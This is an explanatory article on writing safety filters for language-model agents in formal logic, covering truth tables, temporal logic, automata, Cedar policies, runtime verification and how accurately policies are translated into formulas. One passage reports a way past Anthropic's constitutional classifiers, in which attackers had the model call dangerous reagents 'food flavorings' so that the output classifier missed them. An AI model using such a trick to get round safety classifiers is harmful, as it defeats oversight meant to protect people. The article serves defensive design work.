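# Specifying rule-based safety filters around learned models in formal logic

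## What is a rule-based safety filter, and what does it mean to specify one formally?

A rule-based safety filter is a mechanism outside a learned model, such as a large language model, that applies explicit rules to the model's inputs, outputs or actions. It allows, changes or blocks each one under those rules. Developers build such filters around chatbots, the learned controllers of vehicles and other machines, and AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or payment systems.

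The main reason to use a mechanism outside the model is that better training makes bad behaviour rarer but does not rule it out. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of agent runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. Both models are now old, and their successors presumably do better. But a company whose agent can issue refunds or open patient records wants to know whether certain actions are impossible, and a lower failure rate does not show that they are.

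Specifying a filter formally means writing its rules in a language whose grammar and meaning are defined. Any sequence of events is then either permitted by the rules or not, and if the language is suitably chosen, a program can determine which. Instructions in English are rarely this precise. For example, one of the agent benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed contains the instruction "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" without explaining what "unsafe" means.

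### Architecture

The learned model first proposes an output, such as a reply to the user or a call to a payment tool with a recipient and an amount. A labeller then turns the proposal and its context into facts, such as "the recipient is on the approved list". The labeller can be ordinary code, such as a table lookup, or a learned classifier. The rule layer applies explicit rules to these facts to derive a verdict. The filter, meaning the whole mechanism, carries out the verdict by allowing, replacing, or blocking the proposal, or by escalating it to a person.

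*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of filters for agents, treats this arrangement as a mathematical function. The function takes the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action and the labeller's outputs, and returns allow, block or substitute. The verdict must come before the action because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. A blocked action never enters the history, so a refused transfer does not count towards the day's allowance. Escalation is harder to fit in. Ray includes it only on the assumption that the human reviewer never approves a violation, and proves no theorem about it.

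### An assistant that sends email and money

Ray's running example is an assistant that acts for a user through two tools, one for sending email and one for transferring money. Three rules bind it:

- The privacy rule: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- The cap rule: never let one day's transfers to any one recipient add up to more than a fixed cap.
- The revocation rule: once the user has revoked access, send nothing further.

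Ordinary code can establish almost everything these rules depend on. It can look up whether an address is on the approved list. For the cap rule, it keeps a running total for each recipient and day, taking the date from a trusted clock. Before each transfer, it checks that the total plus the new amount stays within the cap. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the assistant has sent a plumber $700 today. The filter blocks a proposed transfer of $400 because it would bring the total to $1,100. The total stays at $700, so a later proposal of $300 goes through. The revocation rule needs a single yes-or-no record.

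"Contains personal data" is a different sort of fact, because checking it can require judging what a message means. A pattern search will find card numbers and phone numbers, but no pattern identifies "the woman upstairs who had the operation in March" as a reference to an identifiable patient. Ray assumes that any person or system making that judgment can make mistakes.

Hong and colleagues reviewed the policies for a set of customer-service agents, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Most of these needed only a check on the arguments of a tool call, for instance that the ticket an airline agent is about to cancel belongs to the user who is asking. The other 33 requirements concerned matters like tone and invented information, or depended on a phrase that needs interpreting. One airline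 rule, for example, forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it". An engineer could replace this with a rule that code can check, such as blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But that would be a different rule, because it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

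The 74% figure would probably be lower for everyday policies. The study drew two of its three policies from the only five benchmarks, of the 80 in the review, that stated general rules precise enough to verify, and a language model wrote the requirements for the medical assistant.

### Propositions, connectives and traces

Rules refer to basic statements called propositions, such as "the message contains personal data" or "the recipient is on the approved list". Classical logic assumes bivalence, the principle that every proposition has exactly one truth value, true or false. This assumption may not suit "the message contains personal data", since two careful readers may disagree about whether that is true of a message that gives a first name and a street.

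Connectives such as "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" join propositions into formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* defines a formula recursively, as either a single proposition or a connective applied to formulas. A rule can therefore be any length, and a program can always break it down into its parts.

These connectives are truth-functional, meaning that the truth value of a compound statement depends only on the truth values of its parts. Many ordinary words are not truth-functional, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* gives "necessarily" as an example. "2 + 2 = 4" and "someone is reading an article in a philosophy encyclopedia" are both true, but only the first is necessarily true, so whether a statement is necessarily true does not depend only on whether it is true.

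The privacy rule comes out as "if the message contains personal data, then the recipient is approved", which logicians write D → A. Its truth table covers every case there is:

| Message contains personal data (D) | Recipient is approved (A) | D → A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | allow |
| true | false | false | block |
| false | true | true | allow |
| false | false | true | allow |

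The last two rows often confuse beginners, according to the University of Vermont course page *Propositional logic*, because the formula is true whenever its first half is false. This is what we want from a filter, since a message without personal data may go to anybody.

Because the connective is truth-functional, the rule layer needs only two truth values from the message. Its verdicts are therefore fast and repeatable, but it cannot detect the labeller's mistakes. If the labeller marks a patient's record as free of personal data, the rule layer looks up the wrong row of the truth table, applies it correctly, and releases the record.

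The other two rules depend on what happened earlier, so a table about one message cannot express them. They must be defined over a trace, the sequence of events or facts observed so far. In the standard formalization, given in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), each step of a trace records which propositions are true at that moment, and a specification defines a set of allowed traces. The revocation rule allows the trace "send, revoke" but not "revoke, send", although both contain the same two events. Temporal logics are designed for stating such rules and add operators such as "always" and "until" to the connectives above.

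### Soundness and transparency

Once a specification has divided traces into allowed and forbidden, a filter can be checked against that division. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), a study of monitors for untrusted programs, requires a mechanism to be sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any behaviour that already obeyed the rule. For a safety filter, this amounts to never letting a forbidden item through and never blocking or altering a permitted one.

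Soundness and transparency are each trivial to meet alone. A filter that blocks everything is sound, because an assistant that sends no email and moves no money breaks none of its three rules. Ligatti and colleagues observe that a monitor that outputs nothing can enforce any property, "but often not in a useful manner". They assume that doing nothing never counts as a violation, which would be false under a rule requiring the assistant to answer within an hour. A filter that passes everything is transparent, but it is sound only for a rule that forbids nothing.

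Two error rates measure these failures. The miss rate is the share of violations that the filter allows, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted items that it blocks. The block-everything filter has a miss rate of 0% and a false-block rate of 100%, and the pass-everything filter has the reverse.

Soundness is the easier of the two to achieve. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that for any rule a monitor can enforce by halting a program, forbidding additional behaviour never causes a violation. A developer can therefore always lower the miss rate by making a filter stricter, until it permits nothing. A low miss rate is weak evidence that a filter is good if the false-block rate isn't also reported.

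### Explicit rules, trained classifiers and model judges

Much of the industry uses "guardrail" for all of this and much else. *Position* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes the inputs or outputs of a language model and determines whether and how to intervene. This definition covers explicit rules like those above and two mechanisms that work quite differently, though both usually start from written rules.

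One kind of rule-based safety filter is a classifier that developers train from written rules. The best-known example is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. They had a language model generate requests and answers across these categories, expanded the set with translations, paraphrases and known tricks for evading safeguards, and trained classifiers on the result. When the system runs, it applies these classifiers rather than executing the rules. One classifier screens the user's input, and another scores the reply after each word or word fragment. If the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

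In automated tests on chemical weapons, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts to trick it, compared with 14% without the classifiers, while refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that lowered the refusal rate on ordinary traffic to 0.05%. In it, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The paper also reports ways past the older system. For example, attackers could have the model refer to dangerous reagents as "food flavorings", and the classifier that read only the output failed to recognise them, even though the constitution did not permit such content.

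The other mechanism is a model judge, a language model that a developer prompts to decide whether a text is acceptable. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chip company Nvidia, includes several. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) describe one that takes some evidence and a chatbot's answer and outputs yes or no for whether the evidence supports the answer. Others check the user's message and the chatbot's reply for harm. With both of these checks in place, GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked close to 99% of a sample of harmful prompts, up from 93% without them. It also blocked 2% of helpful prompts with both checks in place. This was a small early test that used prompts from existing datasets and included no attacks adapted to the judge.

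An explicit filter executes the written rules. A trained classifier learns from examples of them, so changing a rule means generating new data and training again. A model judge is given the rules in its prompt and may apply them differently to two similar messages. Hong and colleagues conclude that classifiers and judges can make violations less likely but cannot guarantee that none occur, which seems right. Still, nobody has written a formula over strings of letters that captures "explains how to purify a restricted chemical", while a trained classifier recognises most instances. One compromise is to use the classifier to label text and explicit rules to decide the verdict from those labels.

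### Where explicit filters came from

The crudest predecessor of these filters is a list of banned phrases. The labeller is a text search, and the only rule is to block any text that contains a listed phrase. Such lists miss paraphrases and block harmless uses of the same phrases.

A more capable approach began in software security. Schneider studied monitors that check a program's steps one at a time and halt it before it violates a policy. One of his example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Its monitor starts in the state "no file read" and moves at the first read to a second state, "file read", where it allows no sends. Replacing file reading with revocation gives the assistant's revocation rule.

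Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. An algorithm computes their filters, called shields, in advance from a specification and a simplified model of the surroundings. By the time *Follow the STARs* appeared in 2025, shielding had a substantial literature, in which the learned policy is a black box that the shield overrides only when necessary.

NeMo Guardrails adds explicit rules to chatbots through programmable rails. A developer writes dialogue flows in a small language called Colang, such as a flow that answers political questions with a polite refusal. When a message arrives, a language model first restates it as a short standard phrase, such as "ask about politics". If the phrase matches a flow, the flow determines the next step; otherwise the language model chooses it.

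For this reason, Hong and colleagues class NeMo with the neural guardrails, despite its rules. Dong and colleagues also group it with ordinary deep-learning systems, and contrast it with Guardrails AI. That toolkit is built around a written specification of what the output must look like, and uses classifiers to check for problems such as toxicity. In the architecture above, NeMo's flows are an explicit rule layer, and its labeller is a language model.

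## Which logical languages can state the rules?

Colang is one of many languages in which a developer can write a rule layer. Some of these languages can refer only to the action in front of the filter, others can refer to the order of earlier events, and a few can add up amounts of money. When a language is too weak for a rule, the developer has to put the missing part in the labeller. The specification then represents the daily cap as a single proposition, "this transfer would exceed the cap", and ordinary code outside the specification does the adding up. This can work well, but checking only the specification will not reveal a mistake in the sum. A stronger language brings the sum into the specification, but its formulas are harder to analyse automatically.

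### Conditions on a single action

Propositional logic is the weakest of these languages. It can state the privacy rule, D → A, as long as each email has one recipient. An email to three people needs three propositions for "is approved", and an email to four needs a new formula, because the language cannot refer to "every recipient". It also cannot refer to past events, so a developer can state the revocation rule only if the labeller supplies "the user has revoked access" as a fact.

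Trigger-condition-action rules also specify when to check conditions and how to respond. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a version for agents. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check when it occurs, and what to do if they all hold, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. One example rule fires on a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so asks the user to confirm. The conditions are still propositional, so a rule about earlier events needs a predicate whose code looks them up.

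### Rules over data

First-order logic adds variables, predicates that apply to them, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("for some"). The privacy rule becomes:

∀m ∀r ( email(m, r) ∧ personal(m) → approved(r) )

This means that for every message m and recipient r, if the assistant emails m to r and m contains personal data, then r is on the approved list. One formula covers any number of recipients. With arithmetic added, the formula ∀r ∀a ( transfer(r, a) → a ≤ 1000 ) limits each transfer to $1,000 but does not limit the day's total.

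Developers often check such formulas with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024) gives Z3 as a widely used example. To check a proposed email, the filter gives the solver the known facts and the negation of the rule. The email complies if no values satisfy both. Otherwise, the values that satisfy both are a counterexample, such as a recipient who is not on the list.

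A solver is useful to a filter when some values are still missing, but if every fact is known, ordinary code can evaluate the formula directly. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that uses a related tool, the program verifier Dafny, to check an agent's whole plan before the agent takes the first step. Dafny must show that every tool call meets its preconditions and that every trace the plan could produce satisfies the policy.

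Access-policy languages restrict first-order rules to one question, namely who may do what to which resource. One of them is Cedar, which, according to *Cedar* (2024), Amazon Web Services uses at scale. A developer could write the privacy rule in it like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"sendEmail", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendEmail", resource)
when { context.containsPersonalData && !resource.approved };
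```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource here is the recipient's address. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. If a developer forgets to write a permission, Cedar therefore blocks the request, which is safer than wrongly allowing it. However, Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error during evaluation, so a request can go through if a "forbid" rule fails because an attribute is missing. To reduce this risk, a validator checks the rules against a schema. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes how the schema fixes the types, attributes and actions that a rule may mention.

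First-order logic as a whole is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is satisfiable. Cedar's grammar is narrow enough to avoid this problem. Its designers translate rules into a form that a solver can always decide, which lets them check, for example, whether a new version of a policy allows any request that the old version blocked. But a Cedar decision depends only on the request and the stored data. The revocation rule would therefore need a stored "revoked" flag, the cap would need a stored total, and other code would have to keep both up to date.

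A first-order formula can refer to the past if the developer numbers the steps. *MANTRA* (2026) describes such an encoding for rules like "assign a warehouse picker only after checking the inventory". The encoding copies the rule's conditions for each step up to a fixed horizon, and Z3 checks the resulting formula. Z3's answer holds only for traces up to that length.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) refers to order without numbering any steps. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use it to monitor language models, with this grammar:

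φ ::= p | ⊤ | ⊥ | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | ○φ | φ U φ

A formula is thus a proposition p, the constant true (⊤) or false (⊥), or a combination of smaller formulas. The familiar connectives are ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", from which → follows. Two operators are new, and two more abbreviate them. Each is true or false at a given step i of a trace:

- Next: ○φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
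- Until: φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, where j is i or later, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.
- Eventually: ◇φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i or some later step. It is short for ⊤ U φ.
- Always: □φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i and every later step. It is short for ¬◇¬φ.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. Suppose that one event happens per step, and that "send" covers both emails and transfers. "Nothing is sent after revocation" is then:

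□( revoke → ○□¬send )

At every step, if the user revokes access, then from the next step on there is no sending.

"Authenticate before access" is slightly harder to get right. The obvious attempt is ¬access U authenticate, but "until" requires its second half to come true at some point. A visitor who never logs in and never opens anything would break the rule. The usual repair is a weaker operator, "weak until", which also accepts the case where the first half stays true for ever:

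¬access W authenticate, short for ( ¬access U authenticate ) ∨ □¬access

Even this covers only the first login. If logging out should end the permission, the developer has to add □( logout → ○( ¬access W authenticate ) ).

LTL can count up to a fixed number. For example, "at most two transfers" is ¬◇( t ∧ ○◇( t ∧ ○◇t ) ), where t stands for a transfer. This formula is true when no transfer is followed by a second and then a third. *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015) reports an earlier result that adding a dedicated operator for such thresholds does not let LTL express more rules, although it can make formulas exponentially shorter.

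LTL can in principle state a daily cap for each recipient on a fixed list, but nobody could write or read the formula. Suppose the assistant pays only the plumber, in whole dollars, with a cap of $1,000. Today's total is then one of 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, and the filter must distinguish all of them because each leaves a different amount to spend. With two recipients there are 1,001 × 1,001 = 1,002,001 combinations, and with an open-ended list of recipients there is no limit. Counters avoid this by storing one number per recipient.

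Alamdari and colleagues give "Do not process transactions that exceed an account's daily limit" as one example of a rule for a finance application. The practical way to state this rule in LTL is to have the labeller track the daily total and output "over the limit" as a proposition.

### First-order temporal logic

First-order temporal logic combines LTL's operators with variables and quantifiers. One of its main uses is to connect two events that concern the same thing. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) gives a banking rule under which a bank must report any transaction above $2,000 within three units of time:

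□ ∀c ∀t ∀a ( trans(c, t, a) ∧ a > 2000 → ◇[0,3] report(t) )

Here c is the customer, t the transaction and a the amount. The interval [0,3] limits how long "eventually" may take. Because t appears on both sides, a report about another transaction does not satisfy the rule. Plain LTL could express this only with separate propositions for each transaction.

Some versions also add up values. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes metric first-order temporal logic, the language of a monitoring tool called MonPoly, which can compute sums and averages over groups of events. One of its example rules permits each user at most five "withdrawal peaks" in 31 days, where a peak is a withdrawal of at least twice the user's average over that period. In simplified notation, the assistant's daily cap is:

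□ ∀r ∀d ∀s ( s = sum of a over all transfer(n, r, a, d) so far → s ≤ 1000 )

The sum is computed separately for each recipient r and date d, and the serial number n ensures that two $300 payments on the same day count as two. The English rule leaves unclear whether the cap applies per calendar day or over the past 24 hours, but the formula has to specify one. Payments of $700 at 11 p.m. and $700 at 1 a.m. would break the 24-hour cap but satisfy the calendar-day cap.

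Operators that refer to the past suit filters well, because only the past is known when a decision is made. If "once φ" means that φ was true at some earlier step, the rule that authentication must come before access can be written as □( access → once authenticate ), without a weak until. *Maris* (2025) describes a system that uses "once", "previous" and "since" in policies for groups of cooperating language-model agents, and runs MonPoly on the log of their actions.

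This expressive power makes checking take more computation. *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring* (2009) analyses a past-time language of this kind. Checking a history against a policy is PSPACE-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. For a fixed policy, however, the time grows only polynomially with the length of the history, and a filter's policy seldom changes. Checking remains PSPACE-complete with an added quantifier that counts past events. Some monitoring questions become undecidable when the monitor cannot see all of an action's arguments, unless the language is restricted to something like linear arithmetic.

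Quantifiers also need a set of values to range over. In the agent language of *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), they range over values that occur in the trace, such as the files an agent has opened, and the checker substitutes each value in turn.

### Automata, registers and counters

A program can run a temporal formula by compiling it into a finite automaton. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of an automaton as a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a function that maps the current state and the propositions that are now true to the next state. Each formula in the paper describes a forbidden pattern of conversation, so reaching an accepting state means the pattern has occurred, and no later event can undo it.

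The forbidden pattern for the revocation rule is ◇( revoke ∧ ○◇send ). Its automaton starts in "active" and has "violated" as its only accepting state:

| Current state | send | revoke | any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | revoked | active |
| revoked | violated | revoked | revoked |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

In the trace "send, read, revoke, read, send", the first two events leave the automaton in "active". The third moves it to "revoked", and the fourth leaves it there. The fifth would move it to "violated", but a filter looks up this transition before the event happens and blocks the event, so the automaton stays in "revoked".

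Compilation can produce automata with far more than three states. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives a double-exponential worst case for LTL, in which the number of states can grow like 2^(2ⁿ) for a formula of length n.

Alamdari and colleagues instead use progression, which rewrites the formula after each event into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. The revocation formula stays the same until the user revokes access, then simplifies to □¬send. A later "send" turns it into "false". These three formulas correspond to the automaton's three states. The remaining formula is readable, so the filter can put it into the model's prompt as a reminder. Developers can also add a rule without recompiling. Progression has a bad worst case too. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, note that the formula can grow exponentially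 without simplification, and in rare cases even with it.

Finite automata can check some rules that LTL cannot express. One example is a rule that every even-numbered transfer needs a human reviewer's approval, while the others may or may not have it. An automaton only has to track whether the number of transfers so far is odd or even. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues explain in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) that LTL on finite traces is exactly as expressive as first-order logic on such traces, which makes it strictly less expressive than regular expressions and finite automata. An extension called linear dynamic logic matches their expressiveness by allowing regular expressions inside formulas, and its computational complexity is no higher than LTL's.

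An automaton's only memory is its current state. Registers add storage for values such as a date or a recipient, and counters add numbers that the automaton can change and compare. Under the cap rule, each recipient's running total is a counter, and a register holds the date, which determines when the monitor resets the total.

Some rules, such as "refunds never outnumber sales", need an unbounded counter even with a single recipient, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. Certain temporal logics can state such rules directly. *Flat Model Checking for Counting LTL Using Quantifier-Free Presburger Arithmetic* (2019) studies one that allows linear inequalities over the number of times each event has occurred. *Offline Trace Checking of Quantitative Properties of Service-Based Applications* (2014) uses another, in which a formula can refer to a counter's previous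 and next values. It gives the example of a limit of three withdrawals in the ten minutes before a customer logs off.

Running a counter takes little computation, but proving properties of counters is hard in general. A machine with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will ever reach a violation.

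The languages do not form a perfect ladder. First-order logic without time handles many recipients but no history, and LTL does the reverse:

| Language | Privacy rule | Revocation rule | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic, trigger-condition-action rules | one formula per number of recipients | labeller must supply "revoked" | labeller must supply "over the cap" |
| First-order logic without time, Cedar | any number of recipients | needs a stored flag | needs a stored total |
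| LTL | one formula per number of recipients | yes | only for a fixed list of recipients, and impractical |
| First-order temporal logic with sums | yes | yes | yes |
| Automata with registers and counters | yes | yes | yes |

### The unfinished trace

Standard LTL is defined over infinite traces, but a filter has access only to the events so far. A formula such as ◇confirm may be false on those events and become true later.

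One answer is to treat the trace as finished. Finite-trace LTL, which De Giacomo and colleagues use to monitor business processes, has the same operators but evaluates them on a sequence with a last step. At that step ○φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next step, so the logic adds a "weak next" that is true there. The revocation rule □( revoke → ○□¬send ) needs the weak next on finite traces. With the ordinary ○, the rule comes out false whenever a session ends with the user revoking access, even if nobody has sent anything.

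Finite-trace LTL is a good fit for auditing the log of a completed session. For a session still under way, runtime verification, the field that studies the checking of systems while they run, commonly uses a three-valued verdict. It evaluates a formula against every infinite continuation of the trace so far:

- Satisfied, if every continuation makes the formula true.
- Violated, if every continuation makes it false.
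- Open, if some continuations make it true and others make it false.

*Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) sets out the two requirements behind this definition. A monitor must not give a final verdict that later events could overturn, and it must give a final verdict as soon as no later event could change it.

Under this scheme, the first-login version of "authenticate before access" becomes satisfied when the user logs in and violated if access comes first. The revocation rule can become violated but never satisfied, because a revocation followed by an email always remains possible. It stays open throughout a session without violations, so a filter has to allow actions while the rule is open.

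A run-time monitor can never reach a final verdict on the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", or □(pay → ◇confirm). After any finite trace, such as "pay, confirm, pay, pay", the formula will be true if every later step is a confirmation and false if every later step is a payment. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for a rule of this form. The formula is also weaker than it looks, since a single confirmation after ten payments satisfies it for all ten. Matching each confirmation to its payment requires a first-order variable.

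In practice the developer probably wants a deadline rather than "eventually". The rule "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" is violated as soon as 24 hours pass without a confirmation. Elkoussy and Perez instead leave "eventually" rules until the agent has finished, when a checker can evaluate the whole trace. That works for scoring an agent, but it is too late to stop the assistant from moving money.

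De Giacomo and colleagues split the open verdict in two, according to whether the rule would hold if the trace stopped now. After "pay", the payment rule is temporarily violated, and after "pay, confirm" it is temporarily satisfied. An operator can then see which payments are unconfirmed, though the next event may reverse either verdict.

The three-valued verdict is not truth-functional, meaning that the verdicts on the parts of a statement do not always determine the verdict on the whole. "Open" therefore should not be treated as a truth value halfway between true and false. At the start of a session, "the user will eventually revoke access", "the user will never revoke access" and "a payment will eventually fail" are all open. Joining the first two with "or" gives a statement that is already satisfied, but joining the first and third gives one that is still open, and no truth table can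 produce both results. Amjad and colleagues interpret "open" as the absence of a verdict. They recover a step-by-step definition by assigning each formula two sets of traces, those that settle it as true and those that settle it as false, and combining these sets instead of the verdicts.

### Permission and obligation

Once a trace has violated an LTL rule, the formula is false whatever happens next, so the rule no longer determines what the assistant should do. Deontic logics separate what ought to happen from what does happen. They add operators for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that", and an obligation not to send can remain in force after someone has sent something.

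A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only when someone has failed to meet another obligation. For example, an assistant must send no email after revocation, but if it does, it must notify the user. Requiring both in one LTL formula doesn't work, because a forbidden email makes the whole formula false whether or not the assistant notifies the user. Requiring only the notification would permit the assistant to send email as long as it then notified the user. De Giacomo and colleagues solve this in linear dynamic logic, using formulas that refer to the verdict on another formula. The duty to notify then begins when the ban becomes permanently violated. Such rules are useful for a filter with a fallible labeller, since a forbidden email may be sent before anyone notices the mistake.

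## How are written policies turned into formulas, and how often is the translation right?

Companies write their policies in English, so an engineer or a language model has to translate them into formal logic before a filter can apply them. A translation mistake is hard to notice because the filter then applies the wrong rule consistently.

### From a sentence to a formula

Hong and colleagues give "refunds above $50 require approval" as an example of a constraint on a company's agent. The first step in formalising it is to choose the predicates. Let `refund(n, a)` mean that the agent pays refund number `n`, for `a` dollars, and let `approve(n)` mean that a supervisor approves refund `n`. Ordinary code can label both events if the payment system records them. The English rule doesn't specify who approves refunds, so whoever writes the predicates has to decide that.

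The engineer must next settle the rule's scope. Exactly $50 is not "above $50", so the condition is a > 50, and "require" presumably means the approval comes first. The wording is less clear about whether one approval covers one refund or every later refund too, and whether the limit applies to each payment or to an order's total. The engineer must also search the rest of the policy for exceptions.

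Then comes the formula. An engineer who has just written the login rule, □( access → once authenticate ), might copy its pattern:

Formula A: □ ∀n ∀a ( refund(n, a) ∧ a > 50 → once ∃m approve(m) )

Under formula A, any earlier approval is enough. That suits a login, which lasts for a whole session, but a supervisor who approves a refund usually means only that one:

Formula B: □ ∀n ∀a ( refund(n, a) ∧ a > 50 → once approve(n) )

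The last step is to test the formulas on cases. In the trace "approve(1), refund(1, 80), refund(2, 90)", formula A allows all three events. Formula B is violated at the third, because nobody approved refund 2. A third reading, C, requires a refund to have its own approval whenever it takes the order's total above $50. If all the refunds are for the same order, the three readings compare as follows:

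| Trace | A: any earlier approval | B: own approval | C: own approval, by order total |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve(1), refund(1, 80), refund(2, 90) | allowed | violated | violated |
| refund(1, 40), refund(2, 40) | allowed | allowed | violated |
| refund(1, 80), approve(1) | violated | violated | violated |

All three readings are grammatical and free of contradictions, so a solver will not reject any of them. Somebody who knows what the company wants has to look at the traces and choose the right reading.

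Exceptions cause a different kind of trouble. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how a language model translated Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists special cases much later. The model turned the two passages into separate rules:

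- operated ∧ ¬travelled → ¬eligible
- deniedBoarding → eligible

A passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated is then both eligible and not eligible. A solver can detect this contradiction, and adding "¬deniedBoarding" to the conditions of the first rule removes it. If the model had left out the second passage, the solver would have found no contradiction.

It also cannot resolve an ambiguity in the original. Under the same policy, a passenger may be entitled to a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours. It is unclear whether someone who waited and took the delayed flight still qualifies, and only the airline can settle that.

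### How much of a policy can become rules

Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 74% of requirements, but this figure depends on what they counted as a requirement. For the customer-service agents and the in-car assistant, they treated each sentence of the policy as a candidate requirement, which gave 120 for the agents and 18 for the in-car assistant. For the medical-records assistant, GPT-5.2 wrote 50 rules from a prompt that did not mention enforcement. An automated hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and derives rules to prevent them, supplied another 38.

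The researchers then discarded 100 of these 226 candidates as out of scope. Some only gave information, such as what a user's profile contains. Others were beyond the agent's control, and a few of the medical rules were impossible to follow with the tools available. For each of the remaining 126, the researchers judged whether any of six mechanisms could enforce it:

- checks on the arguments of a tool call
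- a fixed format for the model's output
- temporal logic
- tracking where information flows
- a confirmation step that code controls
- a pre-written response

The answer was yes for 42 of 51 customer-service requirements (82%), 17 of 18 in-car requirements (94%) and 34 of 57 medical requirements (60%). Only five of these 93 requirements, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking, so most of the formulas for policies like these are simple.

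Even an enforceable rule may require expert knowledge to implement. The researchers left ten of the 34 medical rules unimplemented because these required facts such as the appropriate dosage units for each medicine, and the team had no expert who could list them.

Some of the 33 unenforceable requirements concern the order of steps, which is surprising because temporal logic handles order well. For example, an airline agent must obtain the user's details before the details of the trip. This is presumably hard to enforce because the steps happen in conversation, so no tool call marks when one ends and the next begins. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the agent into two, one for each stage. Other unenforceable requirements contain phrases with borderline cases, which logics of degrees try to handle.

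The team had first hoped to derive rules for 20 other benchmarks from their test cases, but found that the cases often conflicted. One task in a sales benchmark requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer "should be considered qualified", while another requires it to answer a nearly identical question, so no rule fits both. A company that tried to derive its policy from past decisions would probably have the same problem.

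### How often automatic translation is right

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports that 24.8% to 34.2% of automatic translations are semantically correct, meaning that they capture what the text meant.

Both ends of this range come from one benchmark, Planetarium, which the review cites by way of another survey, so the range does not summarise the 38 studies. The lower figure is for GPT-4o with no examples in its prompt, and the higher one is for the best model trained specially for the task. The task was to translate English descriptions of planning problems into the Planning Domain Definition Language, which planning programs take as input. A program compared each translation with a correct reference version.

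None of these texts was a safety policy, so the result could make translating policies look harder or easier than it is. A planning problem can contain many facts, and one mistake makes the whole translation wrong, whereas a policy rule may need only a line. But policies are full of ambiguities and exceptions that appear far from the rules they modify. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the figure as "Very Low", the lowest grade on their scale.

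A formula can be grammatical and still misstate the policy. On the same benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid, but about three in four of those were wrong. A developer who checked only that the output parsed would have accepted these wrong translations. For temporal logic, the review reports that leading models write grammatical formulas over 90% of the time, but it found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% outside narrow domains. Measuring the semantic error rate requires correct formulas or traces to compare against, which a company with a new policy does not have.

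### Comparing independent translations

A developer who has no correct formula to compare against can translate the policy twice and compare the results. A solver can search for a situation that makes one formula true and the other false, and if none exists, the formulas are equivalent. For formulas A and B above, it could return the trace with the unapproved $90 refund. A disagreement shows that one of the translations is wrong or that the English is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translations are right, because two translators can make the same mistake.

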